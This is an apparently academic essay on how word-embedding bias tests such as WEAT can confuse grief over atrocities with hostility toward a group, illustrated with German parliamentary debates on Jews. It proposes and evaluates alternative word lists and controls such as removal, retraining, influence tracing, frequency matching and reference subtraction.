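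A WEAT score is not a very good measure of one-sided portrayal. If every article about a group were a tribute to brave survivors, full of words like "peace", "family" and "honour", the group might score well even though the portrayal was just as narrow. A group that hardly appears in the text may have no reliable score, because there are few word pairs to count. This could make it hard to measure bias against Native Americans, which Kurdi and colleagues describe as mainly a matter of omission.

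The answer depends on what the score is for. Walter and colleagues wanted to know whether members of parliament were hostile to Jews. The narrow definition fits that question, and it treats links with suffering as contamination. If remembrance kept the postwar sentiment score up, the part of the score it accounts for is not evidence of antisemitism, even if the speeches gave a one-sided picture of Jewish life.

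The broad definition suits people who decide what a newspaper covers or what text a language model learns from, because they are responsible for the selection as a whole. If a group appears only in accounts of atrocities, that selection is incomplete. "One-sided portrayal" would be a clearer name for this problem than "bias", since it doesn't suggest that the accounts themselves are at fault.

The origin of the link may hardly matter to someone checking a finished product. Suppose a comment filter blocks "My neighbours are Jewish" because it has learned to associate "Jewish" with violence. The person whose comment disappears is no better off if the association came from memorial speeches. But the checker should measure how often the filter blocks such comments rather than rely on association scores, which Katô and Miyao found track some kinds of behaviour and not others.

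## Which attribute words pick out hostility rather than grief?

Words for specific accusations, such as "greedy" and "treacherous", pick out hostility better than a general list of unpleasant words does. A speaker who mourns murdered Jews can hardly avoid "murder" but has little reason to say "greedy". Still, no list separates hostility from grief completely, because people who condemn an atrocity use harsh words for the perpetrators, and those words also appear near the name of the victims' group.

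### Stereotypes

The study of German debates based its six stereotype views on the strands of antisemitism that Tripodi and colleagues had traced in French texts. The negative words in each list roughly form an accusation, such as the claim that Jews care only about money ("greedy", "selfish", "usury").

Walter and colleagues print all their German words, so anyone can sort them by hand. Some of them also suit text about persecution:

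| Word | List | Use by a hostile speaker | Use by a memorial speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verbrecher* (criminal) | Conspiracy, negative | To accuse Jews | To condemn the Nazis |
| *barbarisch* (barbaric) | Ethics, negative | To insult Jews | To condemn the murders |
| *hass* (hatred) | Race, negative | To accuse Jews of hating others | To describe hatred of Jews |
| *staatenlos* (stateless) | Patriotism, negative | To deny that Jews belong to the nation | To describe Jews who lost their citizenship |
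| *heimatlos* (homeless) | Patriotism, negative | To call Jews rootless | To describe refugees and survivors |
| *unschuldig* (innocent) | Conspiracy, positive | Rare | To describe the victims |
| *machtlos* (powerless) | Conspiracy, positive | Rare | To describe the victims |

In Germany, "stateless" and "homeless" could describe victims of Nazi persecution. In 1941 the Nazi regime took away the citizenship of German Jews living abroad, and in 1951 a West German law gave legal status to "homeless foreigners", who included camp survivors and former forced labourers. Debates about these people could move the Jewish words closer to the negative patriotism list, whatever the speakers thought of Jews. Walter and colleagues added *staatenlos* ("stateless") to the list only for the Bundestag, where this sympathetic use was most likely.

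By a rough count, twelve of the 85 negative words in the six postwar lists (14%) would fit easily into a speech about the Holocaust. They are the five in the table and the words for informer, dark, rule, shameful, despicable, unscrupulous and unworthy. German politicians, for example, often call the Nazi years the darkest chapter of their country's history. In the sentiment view, at least eight of the 23 unpleasant words (35%) would fit. Someone else might sort the words differently, but the stereotype lists are clearly an improvement.

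The positive words can distort a score the other way, making a text look less antisemitic. For example, a speech about innocent and powerless victims moves the Jewish words towards the positive conspiracy list. This could explain a little of the postwar fall in the average across the seven views. *Armut* (poverty) is on the positive side of the economy view and on the negative side of the sentiment view, so a sentence about poor Jews pushes the two scores in opposite directions.

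A few of the attribute words have little to do with any accusation. The economy view contrasts *geben* (to give) with *nehmen* (to take), presumably to capture generosity and greed. But *es gibt*, literally "it gives", is the ordinary German for "there is", and the team reduced words to their dictionary forms before training, so much of the training text for *geben* must come from sentences about what exists. *Geistlich*, a positive word in the religion view, can mean "spiritual" or "clerical", so it will tend to be near "church" and "pastor" even in text that doesn't praise Christians.

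Spelling can also affect which words a list matches. The race list has *hass* in the new spelling and the sentiment list has *Haß* in the old one, so the word may have dropped out of the sentiment view and entered the race view around the turn of the century. The conspiracy list spells the word for "conspiracy" as *verschwoerung*, but German text normally uses *Verschwörung*. If the program looked for the printed form, the conspiracy view probably had no vector for its most obvious word.

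Stereotype lists also miss any hostility that their compilers didn't think of. Someone who accuses Jews of exploiting the Holocaust to make Germans feel guilty may use none of the 85 words. Lists based on French antisemitism before 1914 are especially likely to miss this accusation, which only became possible after 1945.

### Stereotypes without hostility

Even a word that names a stereotype may be close to a group's name for reasons other than hostility. Levis Sullam, Minello and colleagues (2022) continued the French project in *Representation of Jews and Anti-Jewish Bias in 19th Century French Public Discourse*, using 54,403 books and 245,188 issues of periodicals. They now call the strands "streams of bias" because the associations don't necessarily come from antisemitic statements.

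*Juif* (Jew) was always close to "Shylock", the Jewish moneylender in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*. Levis Sullam and colleagues point out that the play's success does not in itself indicate antisemitic beliefs. The French words for "banker" and "capitalist" moved closer to *juif* in the 1850s and 1860s, when the Pereire and Fould families were becoming prominent in French finance. The text behind this shift included both hostile writing and reports of who was founding banks and building railways.

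Levis Sullam and colleagues compared four religions and found that Protestants had fairly neutral scores on most streams but a markedly negative one on religion, which contrasts words like "pious" and "impious". They interpret this as a lasting effect of religious persecution. The score could come from Catholic writers who still called Protestants unbelievers, or from histories that described how Catholics had once treated them as unbelievers. One would have to read the texts to find out which, and they recommend combining such scores with close reading.

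Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, provide figures on how often stereotype words signal hostility. They took negative stereotypes from sociological studies and searched the discussion site Reddit for comments that combined one of these words with a phrase such as "Jews are". Annotators then judged whether each comment expressed a negative stereotype:

| Group | Comments judged | Comments with a negative stereotype | Share |
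|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 2,112 | 1,099 | 52% |
| LGBTQ people | 1,983 | 1,119 | 56% |
| Muslims | 1,802 | 1,159 | 64% |
| Women | 2,976 | 2,081 | 70% |
| Black people | 3,000 | 2,620 | 87% |

Almost half of the comments mentioning Jews weren't hostile in this sense, even though each contained a stereotype word and was shorter than 150 characters. Some comments report someone else's prejudice. Barikeri and colleagues give the example "he just thinks all blacks are criminals", which is biased only without its first three words. An embedding program would count "blacks" and "criminals" as neighbours with or without those words.

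The high share for Black people is surprising, because that list has the most words for misfortune. It contains 24 of the 25 words on WEAT's standard unpleasant list (all except "cancer"), including "grief", "death" and "tragedy", and adds "slave" and "homeless". The search phrase probably explains much of the difference. "Black people are" tends to introduce a claim about Black people, so the search would have missed most reports of a Black person's murder. WEAT has no such filter, so using this list there would bring back the whole confound. The list for Muslims has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it includes "oppressed" and words beginning with "deport" and "detain".

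### Character traits

A list of traits, such as "lazy" or "honest", leaves out events, so it comes closer to measuring regard, which external events don't change.

In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) looked at which of 14,000 words, and which of a subset of 600 traits, lay closest to the names of 14 groups, including Black, Irish, old and poor people. They did not create new lists of insults for each group. The embeddings came from 850 billion words of English-language books published between 1800 and 1999. The closest traits changed a good deal over time, but their average pleasantness mostly stayed level.

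If a group's closest words are unpleasant but its closest trait words are not, the unpleasantness probably comes from events the text describes. If the trait words are also unpleasant, hostility is more likely.

Trait words may not separate hostility from grief, because an account of a massacre also contains them. The writer may call the killers cruel and the victims helpless, and both words would appear near the victims' name. A trait list that contains "cruel" therefore has the same problem as a stereotype list that contains "barbaric". "Lazy" and "stingy" are safer, since few people describe mass murderers that way.

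Trait lists also miss hostility expressed as a noun or a theory, such as "vermin" or "world conspiracy". Mendelsohn and colleagues treat vermin metaphors as a separate component of dehumanization and note their prominent role in the genocides of Jews and Tutsis. But a historian who explains how Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin has to use the word too, so a score based on it still depends on how much of the text is propaganda and how much is history.

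The standard list of unpleasant words is unusable for some groups. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* started from a list of 93 stigmatized identities, including people with various forms of cancer. The unpleasant words include "cancer" and "sickness", so a test that used them would count the name of the illness as evidence of prejudice against the patients.

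### Warmth and competence

According to the stereotype content model in psychology, people judge a group by its warmth, meaning whether it seems friendly and well-intentioned, and by its competence. Prejudiced people can rate a group high on one and low on the other. Antisemites have long portrayed Jews as clever but ill-intentioned, while people who pity a group may consider it likeable but incapable.

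A single scale from good to bad can hide both combinations. If a group scores +0.10 for competence and −0.10 for warmth, it would score zero on a list that mixed the two equally.

One can place a group on a warmth scale in an embedding by subtracting the vector for "unfriendly" from the vector for "friendly" and measuring how far the group's vector points in the resulting direction. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Kurdi and another team that did this for 20 groups, including Muslims, Christians and unemployed people, in 600 billion words and other units of online text. The competence scale used "smart" and "dumb". The stereotype content model predicts that warmth and competence are unrelated or that one tends to be high when the other is low. In the embeddings, groups with higher warmth tended to have higher competence, and IAT scores showed the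 same pattern.

Embeddings may capture the same automatic associations as the IAT. Another possibility is that the warmth and competence scales both partly measure general pleasantness, because "friendly" and "smart" both turn up in pleasant text. Text about atrocities could then lower a group's scores on both scales, which would leave some of the confound they were meant to avoid.

Charlesworth and other researchers have since combined the two approaches by finding the traits closest to each group and averaging their warmth and competence. Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* describes this work, which covers 115 years of books, newspaper articles and web pages. Starting from traits should help, because a list of traits can't include "murder".

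Warmth and competence words may be most useful for detecting one-sided portrayals of victims. If a body of text presents a group mainly as people who need rescuing, the group should score low on competence but still high on warmth. WEAT with the standard word lists can't show that pattern.

### Being wronged and doing wrong

The most direct solution may be to compare two equally unpleasant word lists, one with words for being wronged, such as "persecuted", "expelled" and "enslaved", and the other with words for wrongdoing or bad character, such as "greedy", "treacherous" and "corrupt". WEAT, the seven German views and the RedditBias lists are not built this way, so this is a suggestion, not an established test.

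With $W$ for the wrongdoing list and $V$ for the list about being wronged, the score of a group's name $g$ would be the difference between its average cosines:

$$h(g)=m_W(g)-m_V(g)$$

One would then compare this score with another group's, as in WEAT. Word ratings make it fairly easy to match the two lists. Mendelsohn and colleagues used a dictionary that rates 20,000 English words from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). With these ratings, one could choose words until both lists had the same average rating and a similar spread.

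Here are some invented cosines for a Jewish term in three bodies of text:

| Text | Words for being wronged | Words for wrongdoing | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly remembrance | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Mostly hostile | 0.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
| Plenty of both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

An ordinary unpleasant list that mixed the two kinds of words equally would give average cosines of 0.325 for the remembrance text and 0.25 for the hostile text, making the remembrance text look worse. The matched lists correctly rank the hostile text as worse. The third row shows why to report both averages as well as the difference. A parliament where half the members commemorate the Holocaust and half slander Jews is very different from one that never mentions Jews, but $h$ could be zero for both.

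If both word lists share a subject, its effect should cancel out. Levis Sullam and colleagues get some of this benefit from pairs of opposites. "Pious" and "impious" both occur in text about religion, so a group that appears often in such text moves closer to both words, and the difference between the two distances changes little. The standard lists lack this protection because "rainbow" and "vacation" rarely appear in the same text as "murder".

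It doesn't matter which word is paired with which if one simply averages the differences, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\vec u_i-\vec p_i)=\bar u-\bar p$$

Here $\vec u_i$ and $\vec p_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th unpleasant and pleasant words, and $\bar u$ and $\bar p$ are the lists' averages. The two lists need to cover the same subjects overall.

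The main difficulty is that static embeddings retain little about who did what to whom. "Murderer" and "murdered" occur in similar texts, so a group's name will tend to be about equally close to both. With such words, $h$ would be near zero for a memorial speech, which avoids a false alarm, but also for a pamphlet that falsely accuses Jews of murder, so the test would miss severe hostility. Words such as "greedy" and "persecuted" should work better because the kinds of text they appear in differ more.

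A speaker can also use the language of victimhood against the victims. "The Jews always want to be persecuted" would move the group's name towards the list about being wronged and make the text look sympathetic. Methods that use grammar avoid some of these mistakes. The verb dictionary that Mendelsohn and colleagues used scores the attacker and the victim separately, but it covers only 900 verbs and works only when the group is the verb's subject or object.

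### How much the choice of words matters

The choice of attribute words can change a result even if none of them is about suffering. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compared "door" and "curtain", two words unrelated to gender. WEAT scored "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

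The test used a single word on each side, which makes such extremes unavoidable. Two target words can be assigned to the two sides in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Longer lists are harder to manipulate, but the example shows that near-synonyms can give opposite results.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT can find a difference where the text has none if the attribute words are not equally common. The reason is that the length of a word's vector depends on the word's frequency, and the cosine divides by that length:

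$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec a}{\|\vec w\|\,\|\vec a\|}$$

Under the conditions of their proof, a word is unbiased between two attribute words if its dot products with them are equal. Suppose that this is true of a Jewish and a Christian term, whose vectors both have length 4. Suppose also that "love" has a vector of length 5 and "murder" one of length 3, because they differ in frequency:

| Term | Dot product with either word | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "murder" | Association score |
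|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Christian | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Neither term is more associated with "murder" than with "love", but the Jewish term scores 0.10 lower. Gender lists mostly avoid this problem because "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that pleasant and unpleasant words may not be equally common. The German economy view could easily have this problem, since it lists *geben* (give), one of the most common German verbs, alongside *uneigennützig* (unselfish).

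One proposed measure instead takes the dot product with a direction in the embedding, so it doesn't divide by the lengths of the attribute words' vectors. This deals with unequal frequency but not with grief, because a text that often mentions the murder of Jews will still give "Jews" a high dot product with "murder".

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers to see where researchers get them. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed from the social sciences. In one case, they couldn't find the full list. They found "mom" on a list for domestic work and "fat" and "wrinkled" on a list for ugliness. They also point out that "cancer", on the unpleasant list, may simply come up more often with some groups than with others, which is the same confound as with "murder".

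They then tested how much the choice of words for a group can change a result. Using book reviews, they measured how close several published lists of female words were to the average of the unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance novels but widely varying ones for history and biography, so whether one genre seemed to portray women more negatively than the other depended on the list. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced most of the original findings.

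The book-review test varied the words for women and kept the unpleasant words fixed, so it isn't direct evidence about attribute words. The German study is closer to direct evidence because it kept the Jewish and Christian words fixed and found different postwar trends for different views. But the views are supposed to measure different things, so a cleaner test would compare several word lists for the same accusation.

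Researchers have no agreed way to decide which list to trust. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that the field has no standard for the evidence a bias measure needs, and that researchers justify their measures with a mix of intuition, experiments and theory.

### Building a list

The following procedure combines Antoniak and Mimno's advice with precautions against the problem of grief.

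1. Write down the hostile claim as a sentence, such as "Jews are greedy". "Jews are bad" is too vague, because almost any unpleasant word would seem to fit. Each claim needs its own list, and averaging several lists too early can hide which claim produced the score.

2. Collect words that people have used to make the claim. Historians' studies of hostile texts are a good source, and a dictionary of synonyms can fill gaps. Levis Sullam and colleagues started from one typical word per stream and took synonyms and opposites from an existing database, to reduce the influence of their own choices. Record where each word came from.

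3. Read sentences for every word, including the positive ones. Fifty random sentences in which the word is close to either group's name would be a reasonable start, with equal numbers from each period. Note whether each sentence makes the claim, reports or disputes it, describes harm to the group or does something else. If 40 out of 50 describe harm, the true share is probably between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

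4. Drop the words that people use mainly about events. In the German debates, *Verbrecher* and *staatenlos* might well go, along with *unschuldig* on the positive side. Don't drop "greedy" just because recent speakers mention it only to condemn the stereotype, since that would leave nothing to detect hostility in earlier periods. It helps to try the words on known examples, such as antisemitic pamphlets and memorial speeches from outside the corpus. Also remove words that are too rare, and check that the two lists are similar in frequency and that the spellings match the text.

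5. Fix the list before calculating any scores. Otherwise it's tempting to keep adjusting the words until the scores agree with the history one expected to find. Publish the full list with the words that were dropped and the reasons. If possible, ask someone else to build a second list for the same claim without seeing the first, and report the scores from both.

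## Which controls show what drives the score?

The most informative control is to remove the text about the atrocity, retrain the embedding, and check whether the score falls more than it does after random removals of the same size. To help rule out particular causes, a researcher can also leave out attribute words, trace the score to individual documents, add comparison groups, match word frequencies, or subtract the score of a reference text. All of these controls start from the original attribute list, so the researcher doesn't have to justify a new one.

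The published tests of removal, tracing and frequency matching concern gender, ethnicity and harmless subjects such as musical instruments. Using these controls on remembrance text is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy with those subjects.

### Leaving out attribute words

This is the cheapest control because it needs no retraining. One takes a word off the attribute list, recalculates the score, puts the word back and moves on to the next. It is closely related to splitting the score into per-word shares, but it gives the score that a different list would have produced. In the earlier worked example, with four pleasant and four unpleasant words, the results would be:

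| Unpleasant word left out | Gap between the Jewish and Christian terms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| murder | 0.100 |
| death | 0.167 |
| filth | 0.217 |
| murder and death | 0.050 |

Removing "murder" from the unpleasant list shrinks the gap most, which suggests that subject matter drives the score. Removing "filth" widens the gap, even though "filth" contributed nothing to it, because "murder" then makes up a third of the list instead of a quarter.

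On a longer list, removing any single word may not change the score much. At least eight of the 23 unpleasant words in the German study fit a memorial speech, so removing one still leaves at least seven. It is better to also remove all eight together and compare the result with removing eight random words from the list.

Leaving out words at random is not enough to rule out that a score depends on a few of them. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) used pairs of opposed words to score people's posts for traits such as commitment to a goal, then related the scores to how long people later exercised. When one, two or three random pairs were left out, the coefficient stayed between 0.067 and 0.072, which the paper takes as a sign that the measure doesn't depend on a few words. But three words drawn at random from the German unpleasant list would all be among the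 eight grim ones only about 3% of the time, so a score that depended entirely on the Holocaust could pass this kind of test.

Like the per-word shares, this control can't show whether the text describes the group's members as the victims or the killers.

Reporting the raw gap as well as the effect size helps, here and for the other controls, because the effect size can hide a real change if a control shrinks the gap and the standard deviation together. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the possible range of a word's association score depends on the attribute lists, so raw scores from different lists aren't strictly comparable. Effect sizes are comparable if the target lists are equally long.

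### Removing the passages and retraining

Leaving out words shows which words matter, and removing passages shows which text matters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the passages by subject, before looking at any scores. Search terms can find candidates, but someone should read a sample of what they catch and what they miss.
2. Remove the passages and train several new embeddings that differ only in their random starting values. Average their scores.
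3. Remove the same amount of randomly chosen text and retrain in the same way. Repeat this with at least 20 random selections.
4. Compare the results. If the score falls much further without the atrocity passages than after any random removal, it depends on those passages.

The repeated training matters because scores vary between runs on the same text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained ten embeddings on each of two collections of text. One of their tests compared musical instruments with weapons on the standard lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the effect size averaged 1.32 with a standard deviation of 0.06. In the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia, it averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21. A shift of 0.2 in the Wikipedia score could therefore easily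 be noise.

The same study provides the best evidence that random removals make a fair baseline. The team removed 36 random sets of documents, and only two of the removals changed a score significantly, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. Of the 40 sets the team chose for their predicted effect, 38 changed a score significantly when removed, and the other two contained only ten documents each.

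Here is an invented example of the full procedure for a score that compares Jewish with Christian words:

| Training text (invented figures) | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 0.90 |
| Without the 4% of sentences on the atrocity | 0.40 |
| Without a random 4% of sentences, 20 selections | 0.86 to 0.93 |

Removing the atrocity sentences lowers the score by 0.50, while the largest drop from any random removal is 0.04. If the atrocity sentences were no different from the rest, removing them would produce the lowest of the 21 scores one time in 21, or just under 5%. So more than half of the score depends on a small part of the corpus.

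Some of the removed sentences may have been hostile, so this doesn't show that the lost 0.50 came from grief. The remaining 0.40 could come from hostility, but it could also come from atrocity passages that the search missed, reports of war, or unusually pleasant text about Christians.

The score could also fall because removing the atrocity sentences makes the group's name rarer. Suppose the Jewish words occur 2,000 times in the full corpus, 1,000 of them in the atrocity sentences. Removing those sentences halves the count, whereas removing a random 4% of all sentences removes only about 80 uses. A second set of random removals should therefore take only sentences that name the group, until 1,000 uses are gone. This makes the name equally rare but keeps the mix of subjects the same.

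The size of the removed passages also matters. A speaker may say "Holocaust" once and then talk about victims and camps for ten minutes, so removing only the sentences with the search term leaves most of the subject in place. Brunet and colleagues found that such indirect links can be strong. In their test of science and arts words, some of the most influential articles contained none of those words, only synonyms. Removing whole speeches avoids this problem but also discards whatever else the speaker talked about, so both approaches are worth trying.

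Search terms can also work better for some periods than others. *Holocaust* became common in German only after an American television series of that name in 1979. A search for the word would find little in early Bundestag debates, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that atrocity passages had no effect on the score there.

### When removal takes out hostility too

The main objection to this control is that removing all text about an atrocity also removes hostile statements in which people deny that it happened, blame the victims or express resentment at being reminded of it. A parliament in which many members accused Jews of profiting from the Holocaust could then look as free of antisemitism as one in which nobody did.

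In the invented example, some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 might be over-correction of this kind.

One remedy is to sort the removed sentences by hand and remove each kind separately. Suppose removing only the sentences that mourn, condemn or report the atrocity lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.46, while removing only those that deny it, blame the victims or resent remembrance lowers it from 0.90 to 0.83 (these figures are also invented). Most of the drop would then come from text that isn't hostile.

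However, the fall of 0.07 would not measure the hostility in the second group. A denial raises the score through the same words as a memorial speech, because both put the group's name next to "murder". Fifty denials among several thousand other sentences might hardly move the score, but a historian would want to know about every one, so the number of hostile sentences is worth reporting separately.

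Planting text with a known meaning could show whether a correction goes too far. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, used planted text for a related purpose. They removed every mention of a group from a collection of news articles and inserted sets of sentences they expected to carry particular associations. They then measured the associations in the resulting embeddings and asked a large sample of people to read shorter versions of the sets. The readers' impressions agreed with the associations in the embeddings.

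The sentences came from an earlier study of how news stigmatizes ethnic groups, so this is evidence that embeddings can capture what readers take from such text. The agreement between embeddings and readers may not extend to memorial speeches, because in Kurdi and colleagues' experiments, people who read about an atrocity mostly came to favour the victims.

To test for over-correction, one could insert a few hundred denials into a corpus and then apply the planned removal procedure. If the corrected score is the same with and without the denials, the procedure can't detect that kind of hostility. This test is only a proposal.

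### Tracing the score to documents

Removal requires a guess about which text matters. Brunet and colleagues developed a way to estimate the effect of every document without guessing. They define a document's contribution as the score of the embedding trained on everything, minus the score of one trained without that document:

$$\Delta B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the original vectors and $\tilde w$ for the vectors without the document. Calculating this directly for the *New York Times* would mean training 1.4 million embeddings, so the team approximates it. For each document, the method subtracts the document's word pairs from GloVe's co-occurrence counts and estimates how the vectors of the test's words would move in response, while it holds everything else fixed:

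$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\left(\tilde g_i-g_i\right)$$

In this formula, $g_i$ is the pull of the original counts on the vector of word $i$, $\tilde g_i$ is the pull without the document, and $H_i$ describes how quickly the pull changes as the vector moves. The program then recalculates the effect size with the new vectors. It only needs new vectors for words that are both on the test's lists and in the document, so it is fast enough to cover the whole newspaper.

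When the team removed sets of influential documents and retrained, the actual effect sizes matched the approximation's predictions with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score for gender and science, less than 1% of the text, also cut the effect size in word2vec, another type of embedding, from 1.35 to 0.11. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends this kind of tracing and includes a test of race and pleasantness.

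If memorial debates topped the list of contributors to a score for antisemitism, that would suggest that subject matter was driving the score. Someone would still have to read the debates, because the list ranks documents by their effect on the score, not by the attitude they express. In the gender test, most of the influential articles made sense. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the measured bias, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it.

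But the article that reduced it most was "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some", and three more of the top 25 were about estrogen. Judging by their titles, women appear in these articles as patients, not as scientists. The articles still bring female words closer to science words, much as memorial speeches bring a group's name closer to "murder".

Rare words can distort the ranking of influential documents. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective word lists, because a few documents can move a rare word a long way. In the German study, a few speeches containing *mosaisch*, an old word for "Jewish", might rank high without being typical of how members of parliament talked about Jews.

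Choosing documents by their effect can also make almost any score look like an artefact. Brunet and colleagues reversed the *New York Times* gender score by removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total. A thoroughly hostile corpus probably contains a set like that too, so researchers should choose passages for the removal test by subject, in advance. Tracing is better for deciding what to read or for finding relevant passages that the search terms missed.

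Brunet and colleagues' comparison of instruments and weapons resembles the confound, although they didn't study text about atrocities. Weapons scored as unpleasant on the standard word lists, presumably because people use them to "kill" and "murder", two of the unpleasant words. The team chose this test as an example of a bias that most people would consider benign.

### Adding other groups

Another control compares the target group with a second group that has its own history of atrocity, and with the perpetrators. Each group needs its own association score on the same attribute lists, because a single comparison hides which group moved. For the German debates, one could add words for Armenians or for Sinti and Roma, and words for the Nazis. The likely explanations predict different patterns:

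| Main source of the score | Jewish words | Other persecuted group | Perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of atrocities | Low | Low | Low |
| Hostility to Jews alone | Low | Higher | Higher |
| Hostility to minorities in general | Low | Low | Higher |

Testing the perpetrators too helps distinguish talk of atrocities from general hostility to minorities, because only talk of atrocities should bring the perpetrators close to "murder" and "death". The low scores for both Black and White people in the Pile and in tests of Gopher resemble the first row, although nobody designed those studies as controls.

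Real results will rarely be this clear. Low scores for the perpetrators show that speakers discussed their crimes and probably condemned them, but they don't rule out that some members of the same parliament disliked Jews. The second group is also hard to match. Sinti and Roma have faced much hostility, and the Bundestag has probably spent less time commemorating them, so their score might be low for different reasons or high because speakers rarely mention them.

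The result can also depend on which words represent each group. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) compared 15 words for Jewish, Christian and Muslim subjects with stereotypes about all three religions, using neutral words and ordinary words about people as controls. The attributes closest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes about Muslims, but those closest to "priest" were ordinary human attributes. Across the lists studied, differences between the types of attribute were mostly small and varied a lot between target words.

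Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak show that a single analysis can compare several groups and control words. Their ordinary words about people would be a useful baseline. If a persecuted group's name is closer than another group's name to "murder" but also closer to a broad range of harmless words, part of the gap may have nothing to do with atrocities. Choosing a comparison group because it suffered a similar atrocity is a reasoned suggestion that no published study has tested.

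### Matching word frequency

Rare names can score badly even if the text says nothing bad about the people who have them. Embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency, and negative words are less common than positive ones in ordinary language, so a rare name can end up closer to negative words.

van Loon and colleagues found strong evidence of this in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They adapted an embedding to each area and ran WEAT with typically Black and White names. They then compared the anti-Black scores with surveys, IAT results and housing segregation in the same areas. The table gives standardized coefficients:

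| Measure of the area | No controls | Controlling for the relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five links were significant without controls, and none was significant with them. Three of the links were in an odd direction without controls, since areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly measured how rare Black names were, which depended on how many Black people lived in the area. An analyst could easily have mistaken the first two rows for proof that WEAT detects local prejudice.

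The result for segregation is less clear than the rest. Its coefficient was −0.12 both when the team controlled for name frequency and when it controlled instead for poverty, education, population and region, but it was significant only in the second analysis. So controlling for name frequency didn't remove the link, but made it too uncertain to count as significant.

Shuffling the text isolates the effect of frequency more directly. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia with all its words in random order. This preserved word frequencies but removed any real associations between words. Common words still scored as male, probably because "he" and other male words are more common than their female counterparts. A score based on pointwise mutual information showed no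 clear dependence on frequency, though it was noisy for rare words.

Researchers can also make the names equally common before training. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, randomly dropped sentences containing "he" until the word reached a chosen frequency. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" in GloVe embeddings. The scores for "african" and "european" also depended heavily on how common "european" was.

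To apply this to the German debates, researchers would randomly drop sentences with Christian words until those words were as rare as the Jewish ones, then retrain. If the gap shrinks, frequency caused part of it, and if it stays, frequency is an unlikely cause. Dropping sentences at random leaves the mix of subjects roughly the same, so this control can't show whether any remaining gap comes from subject matter, such as grief, or from hostility.

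It also discards a lot of text and can leave both groups with unreliable vectors. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) found that most words gave acceptably consistent scores when the researchers retrained the embedding, but recommends checking rare words before drawing conclusions from them. The WEAT p-value can't replace that check because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, it ignores how often the words occur together, and an association based on few joint occurrences is more likely to be spurious.

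### Subtracting a reference score

For language models, one can compare what a model writes with what people have written about the same subject. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, did this with 2,219 prompts taken from Wikipedia and two current models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. A classifier estimated the probability that a text shows negative regard for a group. They then subtracted the result for the Wikipedia text from the result for the model's answer:

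$$\text{gap}=R_{\text{model}}-R_{\text{reference}}$$

They made this correction because some of the Wikipedia texts are themselves negative "due to historical content". Some invented scores show how it works:

| Model's answer (invented figures) | Reference | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a massacre as the reference does | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Adds an insult to a text about a festival | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
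| Describes the massacre without mentioning the killing | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Without the subtraction, the accurate account of the massacre would look far more biased than the insult, which stands out only after the subtraction. When a high score mostly disappears after subtraction, this suggests that the subject matter was driving it.

The third row shows how this control can over-correct. A model that leaves out the killing gets the lowest gap, so training models to minimize the gap would reward that omission. A gap near zero is a better target, and someone should read the answers when the gap is large and negative.

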